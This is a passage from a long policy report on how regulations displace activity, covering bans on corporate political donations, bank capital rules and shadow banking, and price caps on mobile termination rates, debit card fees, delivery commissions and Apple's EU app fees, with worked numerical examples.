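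Harvey had no usable records of campaign spending in the 1970s, so she couldn't show that more money caused the change. She also describes two studies that found changes in the same direction after *Citizens United*. Republicans became more likely to win seats in the affected state legislatures, and those who won were more conservative.

### What candidates tell voters

Losing a donor can also change what a politician talks about. France unexpectedly banned company donations in 1995. Before each parliamentary election, the state posts voters a two-page manifesto from every candidate. *How Bans on Corporate Political Donations Influence Campaign Platforms* (Cagé, Le Pennec and Mougin, 2026) compares the manifestos of the same candidates in 1993 and 1997. About a third of the candidates had received company money in 1993, and the rest served as the comparison group.

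Candidates who lost more company money wrote less about their own constituency and more about national politics. The shift was small. A loss one standard deviation larger reduced local references, relative to national ones, by 13% of a standard deviation. Candidates from outside the main parties also used more extreme language. Cagé and colleagues think this happened because candidates turned to their parties and committed supporters for money, and these funders care more about national politics than a local builder or shopkeeper does.

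An earlier version, *Corporate Donations and Political Rhetoric* (2021), found that party money replaced some of the lost donations. It found no significant change in members of parliament's questions to the government or in what they said in debates. The ban therefore changed what voters read but had no clear effect on what politicians did in office. The main weakness is that the researchers had little data from before 1993, so they couldn't properly check whether the two groups of candidates were already diverging.

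More than 80% of the French donors made only one contribution, and many were small local firms. Some of the influence they lost may have been useful, such as reminding a candidate that the town needed a new road. A ban can reduce companies' influence but also lead politicians to give local problems less attention.

### Whether another channel brings the same favour

Lithuania and Brazil both banned company donations, but donor firms lost their whole advantage in Lithuania and probably only part of it in Brazil. The most obvious difference is that Lithuania had a low limit on personal gifts and gave its parties public money to operate, while in Brazil a rich owner could legally replace much of what his company used to give. Brazil's limits on mayoral campaigns were broader than its ban on company money, because they also covered party spending on a candidate's behalf, and the country has no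 PACs.

Enforcement probably matters too. Lithuania's electoral commission audits the parties, which must return any company donation they receive. In Colombia, a mayor who breaks the limit can lose office, and in Brazil, a candidate who overspends can be barred from running for eight years. But all these countries had serious rules written into law, and none of the studies compares strict with lax enforcement. Gulzar, Ladino and Riano note that researchers still know little about what works where the state is weak.

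How easily a donor can switch channels also depends on what he wants. A Lithuanian builder needed an official to tell him his rivals' bids. Paying for television advertisements might help a party win, but it would be a clumsy way to get that information. An American donor who wants lower taxes can get much the same result from a super PAC as from a party, because both help elect candidates who agree with him. Someone planning a restriction could therefore start by identifying the favour and who can grant it, then list the other ways to reach that person.

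The results on contracts should extend fairly well to other decisions in which one official can favour one firm, such as permits, subsidies and zoning. The results also apply beyond local government, since Baltrunaite found the largest effects at the top and middle levels of Lithuania's public administration.

These findings apply much less well to national laws. Gulzar and colleagues stress that donors to Colombian mayors are mostly local business owners who want contracts, and that party labels mean little there. A national legislator has a party line and an ideology, and must persuade hundreds of colleagues. Lobbyists may also be most effective while a bill is being drafted, when outsiders can't see their work. Gulzar and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, which found no clear evidence that American companies received favours in return for donations in Senate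 races. A limit on contributions might well prevent the property developer from getting her zoning change, but there is no comparable estimate of whether it would stop a whole industry from getting the tax law it wants.

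## Deciding whom a rule covers: banks and shadow banks

Brazil's ban on company donations didn't cover the people who owned the companies, and some owners donated in their own names. Banking rules have a similar gap because they cover institutions that take deposits, and a company can lend without taking deposits. When the rules for banks become stricter, some borrowers go to lenders the rules don't cover.

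Governments regulate banks closely because banks borrow for short periods and lend for long ones. A saver can withdraw her deposit today even though the bank has lent the money to a homebuyer for 30 years. If too many savers withdraw at once, even a bank with good loans can fail. Governments therefore guarantee deposits, and central banks lend to banks in an emergency, so the public may have to pay for a bank's mistakes.

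Regulators try to make such rescues rarer with two main kinds of rule. A capital requirement makes a bank fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers lose anything. A liquidity rule makes a bank hold enough cash, or assets it can sell quickly, to repay people who want to withdraw their money.

Shadow banking is lending by companies and funds that aren't banks. These lenders don't have to follow bank capital and liquidity rules, but they normally can't count on deposit guarantees or emergency loans from a central bank. Most of this lending is legal and ordinary. American mortgage companies that take no deposits are shadow banks, as are funds that lend to businesses. Regulators now usually call them nonbanks.

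### What a capital requirement adds to the price of a loan

Suppose a bank lends a business $1 million and must fund 8% of the loan with capital. The $1 million it lends consists of $80,000 from its shareholders and $920,000 from its depositors. The shareholders want a return of 12% a year because they take the first losses, while the depositors accept 3%. Then the regulator raises the capital requirement to 12%.

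A finance company outside the capital rules competes for the same loan. Its lenders have no deposit guarantee, so they charge 3.5% interest, but they require it to hold only 5% capital.

| | Bank, 8% capital | Bank, 12% capital | Finance company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shareholders' money | $80,000 | $120,000 | $50,000 |
| Borrowed money | $920,000 | $880,000 | $950,000 |
| Yearly return to shareholders | $9,600 | $14,400 | $6,000 |
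| Yearly interest on borrowed money | $27,600 | $26,400 | $33,250 |
| Total yearly cost | $37,200 | $40,800 | $39,250 |
| Cost as a share of the loan | 3.72% | 4.08% | 3.93% |

Before the change, the bank could offer the cheaper loan. Afterwards, the finance company can undercut it by $1,550 a year, although its own costs have not changed. The business gets $1 million from either lender, so it has little reason to stay with the bank.

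Each extra percentage point of required capital adds 0.09 percentage points to the bank's cost, and the bank loses its advantage once the requirement passes about 10.3%. An increase from 8% to 10% would therefore move no business to shadow banks. By contrast, even a mild cap made the property developer move some of her money to lobbyists.

The example probably exaggerates the effect. A bank with more capital is safer, so its shareholders may accept a lower return. If they accepted 10% instead of 12%, the bank's cost would be 3.84% and the loan would stay. At 9%, the higher requirement would cost the bank nothing. In practice, taxes and deposit guarantees favour borrowing, so replacing debt with capital usually costs a bank something. *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which advises the US Congress, describes capital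 as a relatively expensive source of funding.

The economist Charles Goodhart called the general difficulty the boundary problem. In *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation* (2008), he argued that a rule that "actually bites" puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage to those just outside it, so business moves to the firms outside. The more effective the rule, the more a firm gains by operating just outside it. If the regulator in the example raised the requirement to 16%, the finance company's advantage would more than triple. Kulveit and colleagues make much the same argument about limits on AI when those limits sacrifice a lot of value.

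A rule that costs banks nothing gives nobody a reason to move business to shadow banks. Some migration is therefore a sign that a rule has had an effect, and a regulator who sees none can't assume that the rule is working.

### Guarantees that kept the risk in the bank

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, large banks set up conduits to avoid capital charges without giving up the business. A conduit was a separate legal entity that bought mortgage bonds and other long-term assets. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that falls due within weeks or months, so it constantly had to sell new paper to repay the old. In *Securitization without risk transfer*, Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) found that commercial banks had used conduits to securitise $1.3 trillion of assets.

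Investors bought the conduit's paper because the bank had promised to pay them if the conduit couldn't sell new paper. Capital rules required much less capital for some of these guarantees than for the assets themselves. Suppose a bank needed $80,000 of capital to own $1 million of mortgage bonds, but only $8,000 to guarantee a conduit that owned them. If the bonds lost $50,000, the bank might have to cover the loss either way, but with the guarantee it would have only $8,000 of capital to absorb it.

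Acharya and colleagues found that banks structured the guarantees to reduce their capital requirements, and that banks with less capital did this more. Those banks had the most to gain from avoiding a capital charge, which suggests that the guarantees were a form of regulatory arbitrage and not just a cheap way to raise money.

When the crisis began, investors bought less of the conduits' commercial paper and demanded higher interest on it. In the 2010 version of their study, Acharya and colleagues reported that banks, rather than outside investors, bore most of the losses from conduits. Banks with more exposure to conduits also had lower stock returns at the start of the crisis. The banks had moved the assets off their books but kept most of the risk, with less capital to absorb it.

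### Mortgages and company loans that left the banks

American mortgage lending moved to companies more clearly separate from the banks. In *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) found that shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

To find out why, they used four developments that burdened banks more in some parts of the country than in others. Capital requirements rose, the rules on mortgage servicing rights (the right to collect borrowers' payments for a fee) became stricter, banks faced lawsuits over old mortgages, and some lenders got a new supervisor when the government closed their old one. Banks cut back more where these burdens were heavier, and shadow banks partly filled the gaps.

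Technology also helped shadow banks grow. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than others, which suggests that many customers were paying for a better service and not just escaping expensive banks. Buchak and colleagues used a model of the mortgage market to attribute about 60% of the growth in shadow banking to regulation and about 30% to technology. An earlier draft, which Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* summarised, put the figures at up to 55% and 35%, so the split depends on the modelling.

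The 60% is the share of shadow banks' growth that regulation explains, while the displacement rate is the share of lost bank lending that shadow banks take over. Suppose new rules cut bank lending by $100 billion, and shadow banks take over $48 billion of it and gain another $32 billion for other reasons, such as better websites. Regulation then explains 60% of their $80 billion of growth, but the displacement rate is only 48%. Borrowers go without the other $52 billion or find it elsewhere.

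The growth also doesn't show that risk moved to private investors. According to Chicago Booth, online lenders relied almost entirely on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages and guarantee investors against defaults. Banks sell them mortgages too, so for many of these loans, the same two companies would cover a default whether the borrower used a bank or an online lender.

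Company loans offer a cleaner test of capital requirements. Lenders often share one large loan, called a syndicated loan, and American supervisors record who holds each share. In *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021) compared lenders in the same loan at the same time, so differences between borrowers couldn't explain the results. They also used parts that banks hadn't expected in the American version of Basel III, an international agreement on bank capital.

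Banks with less capital kept less of their loans, especially when the loans required more capital and when capital was scarce. Nonbanks bought what these banks gave up. During the 2008 crisis, borrowers had more trouble renewing loans held by nonbanks with fragile funding, such as money that investors could withdraw quickly. The prices of these loans also swung more. The danger came from how those nonbanks raised money, so a nonbank with stable funding needn't have the same weakness.

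### Banks that finance their competitors

In 2013, American regulators issued guidance telling banks to be more careful with leveraged loans, which go to companies that already have a lot of debt. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors clarified it. Those banks then cut back on leveraged lending, and nonbanks took over some of the business.

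Nonbank leveraged lending nearly doubled from its level before the guidance, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve Bank report examines the effects of US leveraged lending guidance*. Nonbanks made more loans but not larger ones, perhaps because they couldn't handle the biggest deals. Kim and colleagues didn't find that nonbanks had laxer lending standards than banks.

But the nonbanks also borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for the new loans. Mondaq concludes that the guidance didn't reduce risk in the banking sector overall. That goes further than the paper, which says the guidance reduced banks' leveraged lending but leaves open whether the guidance achieved its broader aim.

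A bank that finances a nonbank's loan is less exposed to losses than one that makes the loan itself. Suppose a fund lends $1 million to an indebted company, using $300,000 from its investors and $700,000 from a bank. If the company repays only $600,000, the investors lose their $300,000 and the bank loses $100,000. If the bank had made the loan directly, it would have lost $400,000. The investors' money protects the bank in much the same way as its own capital does.

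The bank could still end up with as much risk as before if it did more of this business. If it financed four such loans and all four went bad in the same way, it would lose $400,000 after all. So a researcher couldn't tell from the increase in borrowing alone whether the banks' risk had fallen, and would need to know how much the banks lent to the funds and how much of the investors' money would absorb losses before the banks lost anything.

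The guidance no longer applies to national banks. Orrick (2026) reported that their supervisor, the Comptroller of the Currency, had told Congress about rescinding it.

### Who takes the losses

A regulator might be glad to see risky loans leave the banks. If a pension fund makes a seven-year loan with money it won't need for 20 years, and the borrower defaults, the fund's members are worse off. But nobody can start a run on the fund, and the government has no deposits to guarantee. In that case, the capital rule has moved risk from banks that the public backs to investors who can bear it.

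To tell whether the rule has worked, researchers have to trace who bears the losses, because the same amount of lending moves either way. If a bank has guaranteed the loans, as with the conduits, it still bears the risk. If the nonbank's investors can withdraw at short notice, the nonbank may have to sell its loans in a hurry, and a central bank may feel forced to step in.

In several crises, trouble at shadow banks has led to bank losses or the use of public money. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes some of these crises in its *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025*. In March 2020, investors pulled out of money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let people withdraw quickly. Companies and banks that relied on selling such debt had trouble raising money. Central banks in the United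 States and the euro area intervened, although nobody had promised these funds the protection that banks get.

Archegos, a firm that managed one family's fortune, made huge bets on a few companies' shares through contracts with several banks. When the shares fell in 2021, it couldn't pay, and several global banks lost money.

These cases went wrong, however, and regulators have less reason to write about a fund whose investors lost money without affecting anyone else. The crises are evidence that migration can leave the public exposed, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens.

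### Private credit and the banks behind it

By the end of 2024, nonbanks held $256.8 trillion, or 51% of the world's financial assets, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Banks held 38%, though they still held 81% of all loans. The nonbank total is much larger than shadow banking because it includes pension funds, insurers and funds that own shares. Share funds grew by 22% in 2024, mostly because share prices rose. The FSB's narrow measure, which covers only nonbanks that may pose bank-like risks, came to $76.3 trillion, or about 15% of financial assets.

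Private credit, in which funds lend directly to medium-sized companies, is the business that most resembles a move out of banking. The FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) estimated the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. The American market, by far the largest, had tripled since 2019 to around $1 trillion. Stricter bank rules were one reason, but the FSB also mentions low interest rates, the growth of private equity and companies' wish for quick, flexible loans. Unlike Buchak and colleagues' study of mortgages, the report doesn't estimate how much of the growth each cause explains.

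Banks seem to carry much less of this risk than they did with the conduits. National authorities counted about $220 billion in credit lines from banks to private credit funds, including money the funds hadn't yet borrowed. That is roughly 11% to 15% of the market. Commercial data suggest the true amount could be more than twice that, but even then most of the money would come from investors such as insurers and pension funds. Many of the funds also have little debt and don't let investors withdraw before the fund ends, so they can't suffer a run.

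Other links are harder to count. Banks also lend to companies that borrow from private credit funds, and some funds borrow against the loans they hold. Some funds now let investors withdraw early. According to The Asian Banker's *FSB flags supervisory data gaps across 2t private credit market*, about 20% of euro-area private credit funds are open-ended, and about three-quarters of those allow withdrawals at least monthly. American funds for ordinary savers typically allow them every quarter.

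The evidence so far suggests that much of the risk has moved to investors who can bear it. A deep recession would be a far better test, because private credit has grown large without going through a long one. Its borrowers tend to be risky, and some have started adding the interest they owe to their debt instead of paying it.

Private credit is only part of banks' lending to nonbanks. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, told Congress in 2026 that this lending as a whole had grown rapidly, though banks had tightened their standards. The share of banks' assets tied up in domestic nonbanks varies a lot between countries, up to 11.3% according to the FSB. In India, nonbanks get more than half their funding from banks, so a rule that pushed lending out of Indian banks could easily leave much of the risk with those banks.

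### Making bank rules lighter

American regulators have responded to the boundary problem partly by lowering requirements for banks. A looser limit on the largest banks' total borrowing took effect in April 2026, and the Federal Reserve finalised changes to its stress tests in September. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, expected it to finalise new Basel capital rules by the end of the year, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026), a Reuters report from 1 December.

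The Basel part alone would raise requirements for the largest banks by 1.6%, but other changes would more than offset this. The CRS calculated in April that if regulators adopted every proposal unchanged, banks' required Tier 1 capital, the main kind, would fall by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank.

A cut of this size might not bring much business back. In the earlier example, cutting the 12% requirement by 7.9% would lower it to about 11%. The bank's cost would fall from 4.08% to 3.99%, still above the finance company's 3.93%.

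Lowering the risk weight on some corporate loans could do more. Regulators multiply each loan by a risk weight before they apply the capital requirement, so that safer loans need less capital. The March 2026 proposal would cut the weight from 100% to 65% for loans to companies that the bank itself rates as investment grade, meaning fairly safe. In the example, the bank would then need capital equal to only 7.8% of the loan, and its cost would fall to 3.70%, less than the finance company's.

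Bowman wants to stop regulation from artificially driving borrowers to nonbanks, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB To Require Detailed Reporting On Nonbank Lenders*. She also thinks nonbanks are well suited to lending to smaller and riskier companies. The lower weight would probably leave most of that lending with nonbanks, since rated private credit borrowers are often around B-minus, far below investment grade.

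Lower capital requirements reduce the incentive to move lending out of banks, but they also provide less protection against bank failures. A regulator could prevent all migration by requiring no capital, but the next bank failure would then cost the public more. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on who would bear the losses if the loans stayed outside the banks.

### Rules by institution and rules by activity

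A rule by institution covers everyone with a certain legal status, such as a banking licence, while a rule by activity covers everyone who does a certain thing, such as lending to businesses. If a rule by activity made the finance company in the example fund 12% of its loans with capital too, the company would no longer gain anything by not being a bank. Its cost would rise to 4.52%, and the bank would win the business back.

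Campaign law involves the same choice about whom to cover. American law limits gifts to parties but not to super PACs, even when both buy the same kind of advertisement. Canada's restrictions also covered election advertising by outside groups.

The same loan can be more dangerous in one institution than in another. A fund whose investors have committed their money for ten years can wait for a struggling borrower to recover, while a bank may face a run. The fund has no depositors to protect, and requiring it to hold as much capital as a bank might drive out a lender well placed to take the risk.

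Activity rules also have boundaries. In *The law that explains the folly of bank regulation*, the economist John Kay argues that risk weights encouraged banks to create instruments that moved assets into a different risk category without changing their essential economics. A lender facing a rule on loans could similarly design a product that works like a loan but falls outside the rule's definition of one.

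Regulators also need to be able to find the activity. When the FSB asked national authorities about private credit, they identified only about $0.5 trillion, compared with commercial estimates of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Their official statistics had no standard definition of private credit, and some countries couldn't provide figures.

Some dangers are visible only when looking at a whole institution. Each bank that dealt with Archegos knew about its own contracts but had limited information about the rest. A rule on individual contracts could have made each one safer without revealing how much Archegos had bet in total.

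Regulators can also regulate the links between banks and nonbanks. If banks had needed as much capital to guarantee a conduit's assets as to own them, they would have had much less reason to set up conduits. Regulators could have enforced such a rule through the banks they already supervised, without defining or finding every shadow bank. Independent lenders could still have competed for the banks' customers, and regulators would have needed other rules for any lender whose investors could all withdraw at once.

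## Capping one price when a platform charges several groups

A cap on one of a company's prices can lead it to raise another, which is called a waterbed effect. Stricter rules for banks, by contrast, can send borrowers to a different lender.

Rerouting is most likely on a multi-sided platform, a business that serves two or more groups who need each other and charges each group separately. A food-delivery app charges restaurants a commission and diners a fee. A mobile phone company is also a platform, because it charges its subscribers for service and charges other phone companies a fee, called a termination rate, for connecting calls to those subscribers.

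Competition does little to keep termination rates down. Someone calling a friend's mobile from a landline has to use the network the friend chose, so each network has a monopoly on calls to its own subscribers. Genakos and Valletti (2009), in *Testing the "Waterbed" Effect in Mobile Telephony*, cite an estimate that landline companies in France, Germany and Britain paid mobile companies €19 billion more than these calls cost between 1998 and 2002. British authorities began investigating the charges in 1997. Paul Geroski, who chaired Britain's Competition Commission, coined the term "waterbed" during those inquiries.

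### Why the other price rises

Imagine a mobile company that spends $30 a month to serve each subscriber. Each subscriber receives 100 minutes of calls from landlines, and the termination rate is 10 cents a minute, so the company earns $10 from callers. Under perfect competition it charges the subscriber $20 and makes no profit beyond a normal return. If it charged $21, a rival could offer $20.50 and take its customers.

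Now a regulator cuts the rate to 9 cents. The company earns $9 from callers and loses $1 on every subscriber who pays $20. All its rivals have the same problem, so the bill rises to $21. The displacement rate is 100% in money, because the companies had been spending the whole termination fee on attracting subscribers. (If cheaper calls led people to call more, the loss and the rise would both be a little smaller.)

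A company with less competition may keep part of the fee. Suppose it uses 60 cents of each dollar from callers to lower its subscribers' bills and keeps 40 cents as profit. For each dollar of this income it loses, bills rise by 60 cents and profit falls by 40 cents.

Even a monopolist may raise the monthly bill in response to the cap. It has a reason to keep the bill low even without rivals to outbid, because a cheaper service attracts more subscribers and each of them brings in fees from callers. Suppose 40,000 people would subscribe at $60 a month and 39,500 at $60.50, with the same costs and fees as before.

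| Monthly bill | Subscribers | Profit with a 10-cent rate | Profit with a 9-cent rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60.00 | 40,000 | $1,600,000 | $1,560,000 |
| $60.50 | 39,500 | $1,599,750 | $1,560,250 |

Before the cut, the monopolist earns slightly more at $60. Afterwards each subscriber is worth a dollar less, so the monopolist no longer gains by charging everyone 50 cents less to attract the last 500. The exception is a monopolist that could raise its price without losing any customers. It will already have raised its price to the most that all of them will pay, so it has no room to raise the bill further.

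Genakos and Valletti worked out the cases in between. If *s* is each company's share of all potential customers and *u* is the share of people without a mobile phone, their model implies that the bill rises, for each dollar lost, by

1 ÷ (1 + *su*/(1 − *s*)²).

When 20% of people have no phone, the bill rises by 96 cents for each dollar lost with five equal companies, 82 cents with two and 20 cents with one. (The monopolist in the table raised its bill by more because the table assumes a different response to price.) When everybody has a phone, *u* is zero and the bill rises by the full dollar even with only two companies. Nobody gives up their phone, and neither company can undercut the other more easily than before, so both pass on the whole loss and keep their old profits. Companies with high profits before a cap may therefore still pass the loss on to customers.

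### What happened to phone bills

Regulators in different countries began cutting termination rates at different times. Genakos and Valletti used this to compare bills in more than twenty countries over six years. For each type of user (light, medium and heavy), they priced the same set of calls and messages in every country. The regulators had no power over what subscribers paid, so a change in bills after regulation began was probably caused by the cut in termination rates.

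Regulation cut termination rates by about 10% and raised retail prices by about 5%, with estimates of the retail increase ranging from 2% to 15%. These changes are relative to other countries. Mobile prices were falling generally, so many subscribers' bills would have fallen more slowly rather than risen. Bills began to respond up to nine months before the cuts took effect, and the effect grew as regulators tightened the limits.

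The 5% rise and the 10% cut apply to different amounts of money, so they do not imply a displacement rate of 50%. Genakos and Valletti put the rise at about €25 a year per subscriber, with a range of €10 to €82, which looks too large. The average European termination rate was 13 cents a minute in 2005, so a 10% cut would cost a company 1.3 cents a minute. In Britain, mobile networks received about 32 billion minutes of calls from landlines and rival networks that year, or roughly 530 minutes per inhabitant, so the cut would cost companies about €7 per person. A €25 rise in bills would have more than made up for this, yet the study found signs that profits fell. The study is therefore better evidence that bills rose than of how much money moved. Genakos and Valletti based their prices on typical usage patterns rather than customers' actual bills, which may explain some of the gap.

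Vodafone, Europe's largest mobile operator, helped to fund the research and later cited it against further cuts in termination rates, which it said could leave the European Union with almost 40 million fewer mobile users. But when Genakos and Valletti (2015), in *Evaluating a Decade of Mobile Termination Rate Regulation*, extended the data to 27 countries and the years 2002 to 2011, they found no significant average effect on bills. A 10% cut was associated with a rise in bills of less than 1%, with a plausible range from a 1% fall to a 3% rise. They also found no sign that the cuts had reduced profits.

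They attribute this to people having started to call each other from mobiles. The termination fee on a call from a landline brings money into the mobile industry from outside. When a subscriber of one mobile network calls a subscriber of another, the caller's network pays the other network, so a lower fee saves the first company what it costs the second.

In Britain in 2005, landlines accounted for about half of the minutes on which a mobile network could earn a termination fee. If a subscriber received 100 such minutes and called rival mobile networks for as long as they called her, a one-cent cut in the per-minute fee would have cost her network $1 in fees received and saved it 50 cents in fees paid, a net loss of 50 cents. By 2012 the landline share had fallen to 18%, so the net loss would have been only 18 cents. Lower fees between networks can also make it cheaper for companies to compete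 for each other's customers, which pushes bills down.

The differences between countries fit this account. A 10% cut still raised bills by about 3% over the whole period in countries where mobile calls made up a small share of traffic when regulation began, but bills didn't rise detectably where that share was large. Countries with little mobile traffic also tended to regulate earlier, so something else about those years may have contributed. But the theory predicted this pattern, and before acting, later regulators can look up how much of the capped revenue comes from outside the industry.

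### Debit cards and bank accounts

When a shopper pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays a fee to the shopper's bank and usually passes it on to the shop. The Durbin amendment, part of a 2010 American law, required the Federal Reserve to limit this fee for banks with at least $10 billion in assets. In 2011 the Fed set the limit at 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase, with an extra cent for banks that met fraud-prevention standards. With the extra cent, the limit on a $40 purchase was 24 cents, compared with an earlier average fee of about 44 cents.

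A customer who made twenty such purchases a month would therefore earn her bank $4 less. If the bank responded with a new $3 monthly account charge, the displacement rate would be 75%. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Delivery Price Caps Threaten New Restaurant Lifeline* reports that banks recouped the lost revenue by raising fees on products such as checking accounts. That general statement can't establish a rate, and the institute campaigns against price controls. Account charges might have risen anyway, since interest rates were near zero and banks earned little on deposits. A good estimate would compare banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it.

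The exemption for smaller banks also limits how much large banks can raise customer fees. A small bank still collects the old fee, so it can afford to offer a free account to a customer who resents paying $3. In the phone example, competition made companies pass on the whole loss because all of them had lost the same dollar. Competition from companies outside the cap makes it harder for capped companies to pass on their loss.

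Some shops ended up paying more because fees on small purchases rose after the cap, according to research cited in *Regulating Powerful Platforms* (Li and Wang, 2024). A card network might have charged a café 8 cents on a $2 coffee to persuade it to accept cards. The cap allowed 21 cents on the same coffee, and because the network now earned less from large purchases, it had less reason to offer the discount.

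### Delivery commissions

American food-delivery apps typically charged restaurants 30% of the price of a meal. During the pandemic, more than 70 local governments capped this commission, most of them at 15%, but the caps did not limit what the apps charged diners. DoorDash added a "Chicago Fee" of $2.50 an order after that city introduced its cap. After Jersey City set a 10% cap, Uber Eats added a $3 charge the next day and delivered to a smaller area, according to *Platform Behavior under Market Shocks* (2022). On a $30 meal, the Jersey City cap would cost the company $6 in commission, and the new charge would recover half of that.

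Those are conspicuous cases, and the average response was smaller. Sullivan (2025), in *Fee Optimality in a Two-Sided Market*, compared fee changes in areas that introduced caps with those in areas that never did, and estimated that diners' fees rose by 7% to 28%. Before the caps, apps earned about $7 an order from restaurants and $4.50 from diners. Halving the commission would cost them $3.50 an order, and the higher fees would recover roughly 30 cents to $1.25 of that. The displacement rate is therefore roughly 10% to 35%, before counting any lost orders.

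Restaurants changed their prices too. Sullivan found that they charge more on the apps than for direct orders, to cover the commission, and that this gap shrinks from 21% to 9% when the commission falls from 30% to 15%. The food in a $30 order would then cost about $27, which could more than offset the higher fee. But in an earlier version, *Price Controls in a Multi-Sided Market* (2024), Sullivan estimated that orders through the apps fell by 7%, while more people ordered directly from restaurants. Diners may have noticed a new fee at checkout more readily than lower food prices.

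The apps could also change which restaurants diners saw. Li and Wang studied 14 cities and states that introduced caps in 2020 to help independent restaurants. Compared with similar restaurants elsewhere, independents lost orders and revenue, while chains gained. The apps had become less likely to recommend independents, and they had a clear motive, because a $30 order from an independent earned them $4.50 in commission, while the same order from a chain outside the cap could earn them $9.

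Li and Wang describe the caps as covering only independents, but Sullivan found that only 19% of the caps introduced before 2022 exempted chains. Where a cap covered both kinds of restaurant, the apps had no such reason to favour chains. Removing the exemption would be a simple way to prevent this kind of rerouting, though it would also help large companies that legislators may not have meant to help.

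The effect of a cap depends on how strict it is. In Sullivan's simulations, caps of 15% leave diners, restaurants and apps worse off in total, mainly because diners pay more and order less. Caps between 23% and 30% leave the three groups slightly better off in total, because more restaurants join and diners get more choice. Restaurants gain from a 15% cap, but they lose 77% of the direct benefit by joining more apps and cutting prices to compete with each other. The Progressive Policy Institute (2026), a think tank critical of such caps, cites a report that New York City's council voted in 2025 to lift its cap.

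### Apple's fees in the European Union

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to allow other app stores on the iPhone and to let developers direct customers, free of charge, to offers outside the App Store. The Act does not cap the total that Apple collects from developers, and Apple has repeatedly introduced new fees for using these alternatives.

In January 2024, Apple announced that it would allow other app stores and charge developers €0.50 for each first annual installation above one million. The developer of an app with three million such installations would owe €1 million a year, even if the app earned nothing. The European Commission began investigating the new fees that June (Fortune, 2024) and later objected that the installation fee discouraged developers from leaving the App Store. In April 2025, it fined Apple €500 million for restricting how developers could direct customers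 elsewhere.

Apple then relaxed those restrictions and added another set of fees for developers who took advantage of the change. Stocktwits' *Apple Tweaks App Store Rules To Satisfy EU* lists a 2% charge for acquiring the customer, a further 5% or 13% for store services, and a separate commission for Apple's technology. In August 2026, Apple (2026) announced that a single set of terms would replace all of these from 1 October.

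| How the customer buys | Standard commission | Reduced commission | Apple's standard share of a €10 purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App Store app, Apple's payment system | 26% | 15% | €2.60 |
| App Store app, another payment system | 20% | 10% | €2.00 |
| App Store app, link to a website | 15% | 10% | €1.50 |
| App from outside the App Store | 5% | None | €0.50 |

Apple says the vast majority of developers qualify for the reduced rates. These developers save 5 percentage points by using another payment system. If that system charges 3% of each sale, they keep only 2 points, which may not justify the trouble or the loss of customers who give up at an unfamiliar checkout.

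Outside the App Store, the 5% commission replaces the fee per installation. An app with three million installations and €2 million in sales would have owed €1 million under the old fee and now owes €100,000. With €50 million in sales, it would owe €2.5 million instead of €1 million. In Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), the head of Aptoide, a rival app store, says that dropping the old fee could make competition fairer between developers with different business models.

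Apple says the new terms resolve its disagreements with the Commission, which welcomed them and promised to monitor how Apple applies them. Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple's new EU App Store terms still breach the DMA* (2026) reported in September that 18 organisations disagreed and had written to the Commission to point out that 15% for a link to a website is not free of charge. They also objected to the 5% commission, since developers pay nothing comparable to distribute their own software on Windows and Linux. The Commission had shown its approval only through informal statements, so developers couldn't tell whether it considered the 2025 breach resolved.

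Apple justifies its commissions by the value it creates for developers, and it does build and maintain the system their apps run on. But a rule that opens another way to reach iPhone users threatens Apple much less if Apple can charge for that way too. American courts have been stricter about links to outside websites. As of September 2026, a court order barred Apple from charging any fee on purchases made through those links in the United States.

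### Before capping a price

A regulator can begin by listing every price the company controls and who pays it. The list should also include terms that affect people's income without appearing on any bill, such as search rankings, delivery areas and Apple's rules on tracking users. The apps in Li and Wang's study could take orders away from an independent restaurant without raising its commission.

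A regulator needs to check competition separately for each group. A mobile company can have a monopoly over callers and still compete hard for subscribers, in which case it uses most of the money from callers to lower subscribers' bills. A cap on what callers are charged then shifts costs from callers to subscribers and barely reduces the company's profits. The regulator may want that shift. Landline callers had been paying for other people's cheap mobiles, and the cuts in termination rates reduced that burden even where mobile bills rose.

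Capping the total charge would prevent the company from making up lost revenue by charging another group more. If a delivery app collects $7 from the restaurant and $4.50 from the diner, a $10 cap on the total would force it to cut its charges by $1.50. But it could take the whole $1.50 off the diner's fee and still charge the restaurant $7, so a city that wants to help restaurants would also need to cap the commission they pay.

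Sullivan estimated that cutting commissions alone raised total welfare by at most 6 cents an order, while holding diners' fees at their old level and cutting commissions until the apps just broke even raised it by $1.81. To set such a limit, a city would have to know the apps' costs, and if it guessed too low, the apps might stop delivering to distant neighbourhoods or leave altogether. In the 2024 version of his study, Sullivan found that capping both charges could also reduce restaurants' profits, because cheaper delivery would draw in customers who used to order from them directly, without a commission.

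## Restricting data sharing and strengthening large platforms

Privacy rules often make it expensive for companies to share personal data with one another. This can help a company that already collects a lot of data through its own services, because its competitors depend more on data from other companies.

### How targeted advertising works

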